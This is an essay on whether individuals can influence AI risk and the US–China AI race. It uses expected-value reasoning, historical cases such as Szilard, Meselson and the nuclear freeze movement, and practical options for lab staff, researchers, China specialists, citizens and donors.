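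The third premise is wrong, because an action that will probably do nothing can still be worth taking if it might do an enormous amount of good. Its expected value is

change in the probability of an outcome × value of that outcome.

A voter decides an American presidential election only if their state is tied and the winner needs that state. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated the chance of this from polls a week before the 2008 election. It was about 1 in 60 million for the average voter and about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

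Suppose the better candidate's victory would be worth $100 to the average American. With 300 million Americans, that is $30 billion in total, so the expected value of an average vote is

$30 billion ÷ 60 million = $500.

The expected benefit of one vote would be $500 on average and $3,000 in New Mexico. Almost all of this goes to other people, and a selfish voter could expect far less than a cent. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) argues that concern for others can therefore make voting rational even in a large election. A voter who valued a stranger's dollar at only 2% of their own would value the average vote at $10, which might justify a short walk to the polling station.

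A larger electorate doesn't necessarily make voting less worthwhile. With ten times as many voters, each has roughly a tenth of the chance of deciding the result, but ten times as many people benefit. Gelman's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) describes a simple proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance can't be much lower than one in the number of voters unless one side is almost certain to win. The proof assumes a simple majority vote and a forecast with a single peak. If there are a million voters and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, each vote has at least about a 1 in 5 million chance of deciding the election. The chance of a tie is much smaller in California, where the winner of a presidential election is almost certain.

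### The dispute over small contributions

Philosophers have argued about cases like this at least since Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described five "mistakes in moral mathematics":

- giving each person credit for an equal share of what a group achieves
- looking only at the effects of a single act when a set of acts matters
- ignoring very small chances
- ignoring very small effects on large numbers of people
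- ignoring effects that are too small for anyone to notice

In one of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each have a pint of water to give to a thousand thirsty men in the desert. They pour the water into a cart, and the men share it equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. But if everyone kept their pint for that reason, the men would get nothing. Parfit concludes that each person should contribute because together they relieve a lot of suffering.

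Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that in many such cases each act has a small chance of triggering a large effect. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. A shopper who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next order, so the expected effect is

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

On average, this is the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after every sale.

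In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) replies that the shopper may know more than this. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and will print 5,000 more only if sales go above 18,000. A customer has almost no chance of buying the 18,001st shirt, so the expected effect of a purchase is far less than one extra shirt. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers. Norcross, who has defended the same kind of calculation as Kagan, argues that objections based on the complexity of markets fail.

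The same question arises in politics. Suppose a senator will support an AI safety bill if at least 100,000 people write to her. If the number of letters is equally likely to be anything from 50,000 to 150,000, one letter has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing her mind. If she never gets more than 2,000 letters about AI, the chance is practically zero. Budolfson is right that we can't calculate the odds from the number of people alone. We also need to know how close the decision is.

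This is a reason for groups as well as individuals to choose efforts whose result is in doubt. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) points out that the strongest arguments against acting alone often count against acting together too. If the senator expects 2,000 letters, another 1,000 people would also waste their time by writing, but someone who could organise 98,000 more would not.

Nefsky notes in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that petitions and protests raise the same problem as shopping. She also raises another objection to relying on expected value. In her example, one woman drives her SUV for fun every Sunday, while another lives frugally but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one trip by each woman produces the same emissions and the same enjoyment, then by an expected-value calculation either both trips are wrong or neither is. Nefsky finds both answers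 implausible. By a similar calculation about AI, someone who has already given up every weekend could still owe another evening's work, so the calculation is a poor guide to how much any one person owes.

Nefsky thinks an act can help even if it doesn't change the result by itself. Adding a pint of water to the cart may be real progress towards relieving the men's thirst, whereas adding one to a full cart would only make it overflow. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) also argues that showing concern isn't enough, because if the point of giving water were to express support, holding up a banner would do just as well. Her view fits the way many people think about joining a movement. But someone with one free evening still needs some idea of the likely effects to choose between several efforts that could all help.

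### What if nobody can measure the chance?

Pollsters can estimate the chance of a tied election from surveys and past results, but nobody has similar data on how often one person's memo changes a superpower's AI policy, so any estimate is partly a guess. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. Lowering its probability by 1 in 10 million would save 800 lives in expectation, but lowering it by 1 in 10 billion would save only 0.8. The first might justify changing careers and the second probably wouldn't, but few people can tell by intuition which is closer to the truth.

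If the stakes are large enough, a made-up probability can justify almost anything. Some philosophers therefore propose ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently improbable. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that this would solve many stubborn problems in decision theory. But Parfit explains why ignoring them can be dangerous. Suppose engineers ignore one-in-a-million chances, and each component of a nuclear reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days.

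The same applies to useful work. If 10,000 people could each independently reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in a million, and all of them decided that this was too little to bother with, the risk would be about one percentage point higher than if they had all acted.

A practical compromise is to divide the estimate into steps and check as many as possible. For example, a congressional aide might think that a proposed amendment has a 10% chance of reaching a vote, a 5% chance of passing if it does, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe if it passes. Together these give

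0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 1 in 200,000.

The aide can check the first two numbers against what happened to earlier amendments. The last number is still a guess, but it matters less when comparing two ways of promoting the same amendment, because it is the same for both. Expected value estimates are therefore more reliable for choosing between similar plans than for showing that a plan is worth a lifetime's work.

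### Would someone else have done it?

A person can also doubt their influence because other people could take their place:

1. If one person doesn't do a piece of work, someone else will.
2. The result will be about the same.
3. So the first person makes no difference by doing it.

This question is about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Parfit imagines choosing between saving one stranger's life and another's arm. If someone else will certainly save the life but nobody else can save the arm, he thinks we should save the arm.

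Other people's help doesn't always reduce a person's impact. In another of Parfit's examples, four rescuers can save a hundred trapped miners, but only if all four take part. Each one then makes a difference of a hundred lives. If a fifth person joins, that person adds nothing and should help elsewhere. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* describes a debater who wins by two judges to one. Either judge in the majority could have reversed the result, and so could the debater by arguing badly. Similarly, a negotiator, a scientist and a president could each be necessary for the same AI agreement without being solely responsible for it.

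Replacement is often partial. Suppose a safety researcher would do work worth 10 units a year, and the next-best applicant would do work worth 9. If the employer would certainly hire that applicant instead, the researcher adds only 1 unit by taking the job. But if there is a 50% chance that the job would stay empty, the researcher adds

10 − (0.5 × 9) = 5.5 units.

This leaves out what both people would do in other jobs. It also leaves out the effect of delay, which could matter a lot if superintelligence is close, because a safety test that arrives a year late may be too late for the model it was meant to test.

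A person is easiest to replace in a well-paid job with many good applicants, or when hundreds of others are already making the same argument. They are harder to replace when the work needs a rare combination of skills, such as knowledge of chip security, fluent Chinese and experience of arms control. Access to information can matter even more than skills. If an AI company hides a bad test result, only people who have seen it can report it, and most of them may be unwilling to risk their jobs.

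Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of American missiles in 1983, thought it mattered that he was the one on duty. He later said that his colleagues had purely military training and would have reported an attack. He may have been right, although his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

AI companies and governments use the replacement argument too. A company may say that a rival would build a dangerous model anyway, and American politicians often say this about China. But if the rival would build its model later, or build a weaker one, holding back still changes the outcome.

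### Larger forces and unforeseeable effects

Even someone with rare skills and good access might be powerless for another reason:

1. National interests, money and technology determine whether countries race.
2. One person can't change any of these.
3. So one person can affect only the details.

A person who does have influence faces a different problem:

1. The effects of an action depend on how governments and companies react, often for decades.
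2. Nobody can predict those reactions well enough to know whether the action will help or harm.
3. So nobody has good reason to expect any action to help.

The philosopher James Lenman used a version of the second argument against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. *The Cluelessness Objection* replies that saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, even though nobody knows what the child's distant descendants will do. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that in simple cases we can treat unknown good and bad effects as equally likely, so they cancel out.

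Greaves also recognises harder cases, in which there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Many actions on AI are like this, including safety research that could make companies confident enough to take more risks. These effects won't cancel out just because nobody can measure them. Still, a person can often find out more before acting and choose steps that are easier to reverse.

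History offers some evidence on whether individuals can make a difference despite larger forces. In three cases from the Cold War and the years before it, people tried to influence dangerous technologies, but it is hard to say what they achieved.

### Szilard and the letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany after Hitler came to power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. After chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms in December 1938, he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1939 he helped draft a warning to President Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered the letter in October, and Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium.

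The committee was slow and at first provided only $6,000 for experiments. The American project grew much faster from late 1941, after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Historians therefore disagree about whether the letter sped up the bomb or just created a committee that achieved little. Physicists in several countries already understood the basic idea, so the United States would probably have started a project without Szilard.

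But even a small change in timing could have mattered. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and Japan surrendered in August. If the project had started a few months later, the war might have ended before anyone could use an atomic bomb.

Szilard couldn't have predicted most of what followed. He had helped to start a race with Germany, but in 1942 German officials decided not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first announcing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition didn't reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

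Szilard's fear was still reasonable in 1939, when Germany could really have become the only country with atomic bombs. His mistake is most relevant to people who want their country to build superintelligence because they believe a rival is about to build it. They should keep checking whether the rival is really trying to.

### Meselson and biological weapons

In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. When he visited the army's biological weapons laboratories, an officer told him that such weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a good reason for the United States not to develop them, since poorer countries could copy them.

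Meselson spent the next few years making this case to officials and helped organise a petition that about 5,000 scientists signed. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson sent Kissinger papers on the subject, and in November Nixon renounced biological weapons.

Nixon had other reasons to do so, including his advisers' doubts about the weapons' military value. In 1968 nerve gas from an army test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah. The government also faced protests over its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review of the whole programme. Historians disagree about whether scientists changed the government's mind or gave Nixon good arguments for a popular decision that had few drawbacks for him.

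Meselson's argument about cheap weapons became part of the government's reasoning. Someone else in Washington could have thought of it, but few people had his knowledge of biology, experience in arms control and personal connection to Kissinger. This makes him a better example of individual influence than most, even though Nixon might have made the same decision without him.

Nixon's decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. Despite his expertise, Meselson made the serious error of finding the false Soviet explanation for the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths plausible, as did other American scientists. But he kept looking for evidence that could correct the error, and he later led a team that investigated in Sverdlovsk and showed that the anthrax had come from the military plant.

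### The nuclear freeze movement

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was simple enough for people without technical knowledge to support. In June 1982 perhaps a million people gathered in New York to oppose the arms race. That year, ten states held referendums on a freeze, and voters in nine of them supported it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983.

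The movement never achieved a nuclear freeze. President Reagan opposed it and won 49 states in the 1984 election. But he also became more willing to negotiate, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty that eliminated both countries' intermediate-range missiles.

Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the anti-nuclear movement, gives public pressure much of the credit for this change. Other historians emphasise Reagan's horror of nuclear war, a war scare in late 1983, the American military build-up or Gorbachev's desire for better relations. All of these came before the treaty, so we can't tell from their order which mattered most. The protests probably made it politically riskier for Reagan to appear uninterested in arms control, but Gorbachev's willingness to make large concessions was essential.

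The movement may also have had an effect its members didn't want. Some historians think Reagan announced his plan for a missile defence system, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars", partly in response to the demand for a freeze. In 1986 a dispute over that plan prevented Reagan and Gorbachev from agreeing on much deeper cuts in nuclear weapons.

It is easier to imagine the movement without any one marcher than without Forsberg. But her proposal would have had little influence if nobody had marched or voted for it. A marcher's contribution was more like a pint of water in Parfit's cart, and its value depended on whether the movement still needed people.

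### The people who failed

In all three cases, governments had reasons of their own to act. The scientists who discussed missile defence at Pugwash also had to wait until their leaders wanted a deal. Larger forces therefore seem to limit what individuals can achieve, but can still leave open when a government acts and which option it chooses. Someone who has prepared a good proposal before the government needs one may have more influence than someone who starts during a crisis.

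These cases are a biased sample, because people write more about scientists who reached the president than about those whose letters went unanswered. Even famous people with good access to leaders often failed. In May 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and urged him to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb, hoping to prevent an arms race. Churchill rejected the idea, and that September he and Roosevelt agreed that officials should look into Bohr's activities.

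The historical record also misses some successes. The public didn't learn what Petrov had done until the 1990s, and other people may have prevented disasters without the public ever finding out. To estimate an individual's chances fairly, historians would need a list of everyone who tried to influence a decision, including those who failed, and they rarely have one.

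## What can individuals do, and what is known to work?

Contacting a legislator about a particular bill is the best-tested action, and it has changed votes in American state legislatures. No published experiment seems to have tested this on AI or on relations with China, where the effect is probably smaller. People with unusual skills or access, such as AI company staff, chip engineers and China specialists, can probably do more, but the evidence about them comes from history and recent events, so it is harder to interpret.

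### AI company staff

On 28 July 2026, employees of several American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about automated AI research. It warned that AI could soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace this research deliberately. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't ask for a pause, so people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down.

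A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 1,134 people signed on the first day, 267 of them anonymously. The total later reached at least 1,293, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. The signers included Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A rough count quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed on the first day, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Zvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

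Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI if development accelerated enough, and that it hoped to help build the tools. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

Some of what the signatories wanted has since happened. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in August, and OpenAI has agreed to admit at least some form of embedded evaluators, as Zvi, in *AI #197*, reports. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists five:

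- companies must assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally
- independent testers must check it, and the government can block it
- outside evaluators work inside each company
- companies may have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor
- companies must meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable

Anthropic has also delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 staff from capabilities work to safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Six weeks is about a fifth of China's average lag, so the company gave up more by doing this than by signing a letter. But there is no public sign that Washington has started the international effort the signatories asked for. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry,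 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

We can't tell how much the letter contributed to any of this. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week earlier, which gave companies a strong reason to act even without the letter. Anthropic had already argued in June for having the option to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called for an international watchdog.

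The letter may have mattered most by showing people what their rivals thought. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because it would create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge is useful if the race is a stag hunt, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. But none of the leading signatories works for a Chinese company, so Americans learned little from it about whether Chinese developers would hold back too.

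A letter like this can also do harm. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the mild wording could make readers believe that ordinary security measures will be enough. Zvi replies that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Fortune (2026) suggests the letter was also cautious because the government had recently held up models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view that no lab could risk slowing down alone. A company can use that view to seek an agreement or to excuse continuing without one.

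### Leaving, reporting and choosing an employer

A resignation can draw attention to a problem and sometimes change a company's policy. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on such agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. That made it easier for others to speak out, but it didn't slow AI development. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, has since pledged to donate his equity. It is too early to know whether his departure changed anything.

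Leaving an AI company can backfire if it replaces a cautious employee with a less cautious one. Someone who has seen a hidden test result may do more good by reporting it than by quitting. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but its main protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage those risks, so an engineer on another team has good reason to talk to a lawyer first. Sending documents to a journalist is riskier than using a legal reporting channel, and could reveal secrets that help a rival or a criminal.

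People choosing between jobs have some influence too. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from someone who benefits from the practice he describes, but giving such feedback takes an applicant little effort. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also argues that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence encourages others to race, which is a reason to be careful about joining even a company with good practices.

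### Researchers and engineers

Technical researchers can work on the unfinished tools for verification, without which governments can't choose a verified agreement.

Nuclear test bans are an encouraging precedent, but progress was slow. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on how many inspections they needed to tell explosions from earthquakes. The American government then spent heavily on seismology, and scientists became much better at telling the two apart, which made a wider ban possible. In 1996 a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature, with a worldwide network of sensors to detect violations. That was 33 years after the first ban, and the treaty still hasn't come into force.

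Safety testers can find dangerous abilities before a model's release, and security engineers can stop a spy from stealing the model. Security work seems especially useful because it protects the lead if the race continues and makes a pause safer if governments agree to one. Anthropic says it recently fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities of its own, which suggests there is plenty to do.

These jobs also carry risks. A flawed inspection device could lead a government to trust a rival that was cheating. A company could use a better safety test to justify releasing a model sooner. Before taking a job, a researcher could ask whether anyone has ever delayed a model because of the team's results.

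### China specialists

Few people understand both AI and China well. 80,000 Hours' career review *China-related AI safety and governance* estimates that only around 100 people were working full-time on AI coordination between China and the West in 2021, though this is a rough guess and now dated. The review recommends this career path for people who are unusually well suited to it, but describes its own investigation as shallow.

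The work includes research at a think tank, safety research in a Chinese or Western lab, advising companies, and translating documents. Translation is valuable because, without it, an American official who can't read Chinese may never learn that a Chinese official fears the same accident. Jeffrey Ding, who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, has pointed out that Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western writing on AI, while much less Chinese writing is translated for Western readers.

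Even so, the review expects the typical person on this path to have little impact. To have a large one, four conditions must hold:

1. The person is in a position to influence an important decision at the right time.
2. They have the knowledge and judgement to improve it.
3. AI turns out to have very large risks or benefits.
4. Coordination is possible but wouldn't happen without help.

If each of the four had an independent 50% chance of holding, all four would hold about 6% of the time. 80,000 Hours still recommends the path because the impact could be very large if they all hold, and because knowledge of China is useful in many other careers.

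A specialist could also make things worse. The review warns especially against acting alone when one person's mistake could damage the whole field. For example, a specialist who arranges a badly prepared meeting between American and Chinese officials might make both sides less willing to meet again. One who joins a Chinese lab to work on safety might mostly help it build better models.

The personal risks depend on nationality and career plans. Long stays in China or close contact with Chinese nationals can make it harder to get an American security clearance, and 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit could rule someone out of some Western government jobs. Chinese nationals face more scrutiny when they study or work on AI in the United States, and Britain vets Chinese postgraduates in some sensitive subjects. The United States restricts trade with Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime, so working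 for them could limit someone's later options. In 2021 China imposed sanctions on Europe's leading think tank on China. Anyone considering this path should ask people in the jobs they eventually want before moving abroad.

### Citizens: contacting legislators

Three field experiments have tested whether American state legislators respond to their voters. In each, the researchers chose at random which legislators would receive messages, so they could compare them with similar legislators who didn't.

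| Experiment | What legislators received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bergan (2009), New Hampshire | Emails from supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill | Support for the bill rose by roughly 20 percentage points |
| Bergan and Cole (2015), Michigan | Phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill | Support rose by about 12 points |
| Butler and Nickerson (2011), New Mexico | Survey results from their own district on the governor's spending plans | Legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted |

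In the New Mexico experiment, researchers surveyed 10,690 people and sent the results to half of the legislators. The experiment suggests that some politicians vote against their constituents' wishes because they don't know what those wishes are.

These effects are surprisingly large for such small actions, but each experiment covered only one legislature and a few votes. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer's *The Limits of Lobbying* reports four other lobbying experiments in two state legislatures, none of which found a clear effect.

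The results probably apply only weakly to Congress. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents about 3,500 people, while a member of the US House represents about 760,000 and has staff to sort messages. A few dozen emails are much less noticeable in Washington. Members of Congress also have firmer views on China than most state legislators have on smoking at work, and party leaders and companies put more pressure on them.

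Foreign policy is also difficult for individuals to influence because the president negotiates with China and runs the export controls. But Congress can fund verification research, hold hearings and make safety rules for American companies. Public pressure has sometimes affected decisions about war. In 2013 President Obama asked Congress to approve strikes on Syria, and many congressional offices reported that callers overwhelmingly opposed them. Support in Congress looked weak, and neither chamber held a final vote. But Russia had meanwhile proposed removing Syria's chemical weapons, so the calls may not have been decisive.

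A message is more likely to matter if it is about a specific bill close to a vote. A staff member may just add a general email about AI to a tally of people who want regulation. In late 2026 a voter could ask about Amodei's proposals, or about the bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. It makes sense to check first what the bill does about China, because the United States could eventually lose its lead if it halted for a long time without matching Chinese limits.

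### Protest and public opinion

The best evidence about protest comes from the rallies held on 15 April 2009 by the Tea Party, a conservative American movement. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it didn't, since rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to politics. Places with good weather had larger rallies and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester seems to have produced more than one additional Republican vote.

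This is better evidence about national politics than the state experiments, but it doesn't show that every protest helps. The Tea Party could work through an existing party and had an election the following year. AI is a less partisan issue, so a movement to slow it down might win support from both parties but find it harder to reward either. A protest that frightened or annoyed people could also make the cause less popular.

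Many Americans already want slower AI development. In a poll reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), 64% said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another survey, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

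People answer polls about AI differently when the questions mention China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on slowing down if the United States might fall behind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most people wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, yet most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

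Respondents to a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters were much more in favor of cooperation. Asked to choose, 85% preferred working with China to reduce AI risks over advancing AI as fast as possible, according to China Review News. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce catastrophic threats, helped commission the poll, and the pollsters didn't mention in this question that America might lose its lead by cooperating. A politician can therefore find a poll to support either position. People who want to persuade a particular representative could copy the New Mexico experiment and survey that representative's district, mentioning in the question that America might lose its lead.

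### People in other countries

A Canadian who wanted to end the race asked an online forum what people in third countries could do, and suggested that several countries ban the use of models above a capability limit set just beyond the current frontier. Companies would then have fewer customers for more powerful models and less reason to build them. The poster also suggested that the same countries set up a joint safety institute to attract researchers who would rather not take part in the race.

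The first idea would need a large group of rich countries, because American companies could easily do without Canada's market alone. It also wouldn't stop companies from using new models internally, including to automate AI research. The second idea might attract some good researchers, but it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries and computing power.

Canada has led this kind of effort before. In 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines without waiting for the great powers. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The United States has barely used such mines since 1991, but its restraint began before the treaty. Russia has laid enormous numbers in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty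 because they feared Russia. Middle powers can therefore set a standard that many countries follow, but they may not be able to make rivals who feel threatened follow it.

Some third countries have more direct influence. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and South Korea makes much of the memory for AI chips, so a Dutch or Korean official could help make chip monitoring possible. Canada's main strength is its researchers. People who answered the Canadian's question also suggested showing other countries that good AI rules can work. One of them had recently worked in the Canadian defence department's new AI centre and was surprised that its policy team was assigned to write an AI safety report. A civil servant on a team like that may have more influence than outsiders would expect.

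Pressure from third countries could slow the United States without slowing China. Canada and the Netherlands, for example, have much more influence in Washington than in Beijing. They can reduce this risk by asking for limits that take effect only when both the United States and China accept them.

### People in China

People in China can work on safety at universities and AI companies, help write technical standards, or advise officials. Zvi notes that Concordia AI, for example, has tested a DeepSeek model for safety. 80,000 Hours thinks research at Chinese think tanks could be especially influential, because most have links to the government and can reach officials more directly than many Western think tanks. The best jobs usually go to graduates of top Chinese universities, and citizenship matters most in work close to the government. A visa programme that began in October 2025 has made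 it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to work in China.

Public campaigning is much riskier in China, where citizens can't safely organise a protest against the government's AI strategy. A 2017 law also puts foreign non-profit groups under police supervision. Since 2023 China's counter-espionage law has covered documents and data related to national security, which it defines vaguely. A researcher who shared an unpublished safety result with a foreign colleague could therefore be in danger even if both had good intentions.

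Jiang Yanyong, a retired military doctor, showed that speaking out in China can work but is dangerous. In April 2003 he revealed that Beijing had far more SARS cases than the government admitted. Less than two weeks later, the Communist Party removed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and officials began to report many more cases. But in 2004 the authorities detained him for several weeks after he criticised the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. People outside China shouldn't urge anyone to take a risk like this. They can help by keeping joint work to subjects that both governments allow, and by letting their Chinese colleagues decide what is safe to discuss.

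### Donating

A donor can pay for work they couldn't do themselves, such as building a verification device or translating Chinese policy papers. Zvi recommends that donors take the time to choose for themselves. For people with a lot to give but no time to choose, he suggests a service called Lightcone Commons, though he is one of its recommenders. The effect of a donation depends mainly on whether another donor would have paid for the work anyway, so small donors matter most where large foundations can't or won't give much.

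Individuals can donate to American political campaigns, where the law limits how much each person can give to a candidate. Donations can also help people get meetings with officials. In a 2016 experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman arranged for a political group to request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet the attendees when the group said they were donors. This doesn't show that the meetings changed any votes, and people who dislike money in politics may not want to take part. Foreign citizens who aren't permanent residents can't legally donate to American campaigns.

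### Public argument, and how a warning can feed the race

Writers and speakers can change what officials fear, but a warning about superintelligence may make an official want to build it first. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which a race with China can end in human extinction. When an interviewer asked about pausing, Vance worried that China might not pause and that Americans could then end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. He took the technology seriously but wasn't convinced that the United States should hold back.

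The threshold above which racing alone is a bad bet, W ÷ (W + D), shows how this happens. With W = 1 for winning and D = 9 for a catastrophe, it is 10%. An official who thinks the risk is 15% should hold back if he trusts China to do the same. Now suppose an essay on the power of superintelligence convinces him that winning is worth three times as much. The threshold becomes

3 ÷ (3 + 9) = 25%,

so he should race, even though he still thinks the risk is 15%.

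A writer can make this less likely by explaining why the winner might not be able to control the AI it built, and by describing how the two countries could check each other, since a frightened country with no way to trust its rival goes back to racing. Exaggerating China's progress is especially risky, because officials may remember the threat and forget the proposed agreement.

### Two people compared

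Suppose an engineer who designs secure chips and a nurse in Ohio both want the United States and China to have a reliable device for monitoring AI chips when they need it. A small team is already trying to build one.

The engineer could join the team for two years (about 4,000 hours). She thinks joining would raise its chance of finishing in time from 30% to 34%. The next-best applicant would raise it to 32%, so her own contribution is two percentage points.

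The nurse could spend 20 hours organising neighbours to call his representative about a bill to fund the team. He assumes the calls would make the representative 1 percentage point more likely to support the bill, a twelfth of the effect in Michigan. He also assumes a 1 in 200 chance that this vote decides whether the bill passes, and that the money would raise the team's chance of success by five points. Together these give

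0.01 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 1 in 400,000.

| | Engineer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 4,000 | 20 |
| Increase in the chance of success | 1 in 50 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Increase per hour | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 8 million |

On these made-up numbers, an hour of the engineer's work does 40 times as much good.

The nurse might do better by donating. If hiring an engineer for two years costs $400,000 and the team can't afford one, a gift of $4,000 pays for a hundredth of the four-point improvement. At $40 an hour after tax, he would need 100 hours to earn it, so each hour would add 1 in 250,000, almost as much as an hour of the engineer's work. If there were a 90% chance that another donor would have paid, this would fall to 1 in 2.5 million, still about three times as much as the calls.

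His best choice could also depend on where he lives. If his representative chairs the committee that will decide on the money, the chance that the representative's support is decisive might be 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 200. His calls would then add 1 in 10,000 to the chance of success, or 1 in 200,000 per hour. The engineer's hourly figure is the same, although she would work 200 times as many hours.
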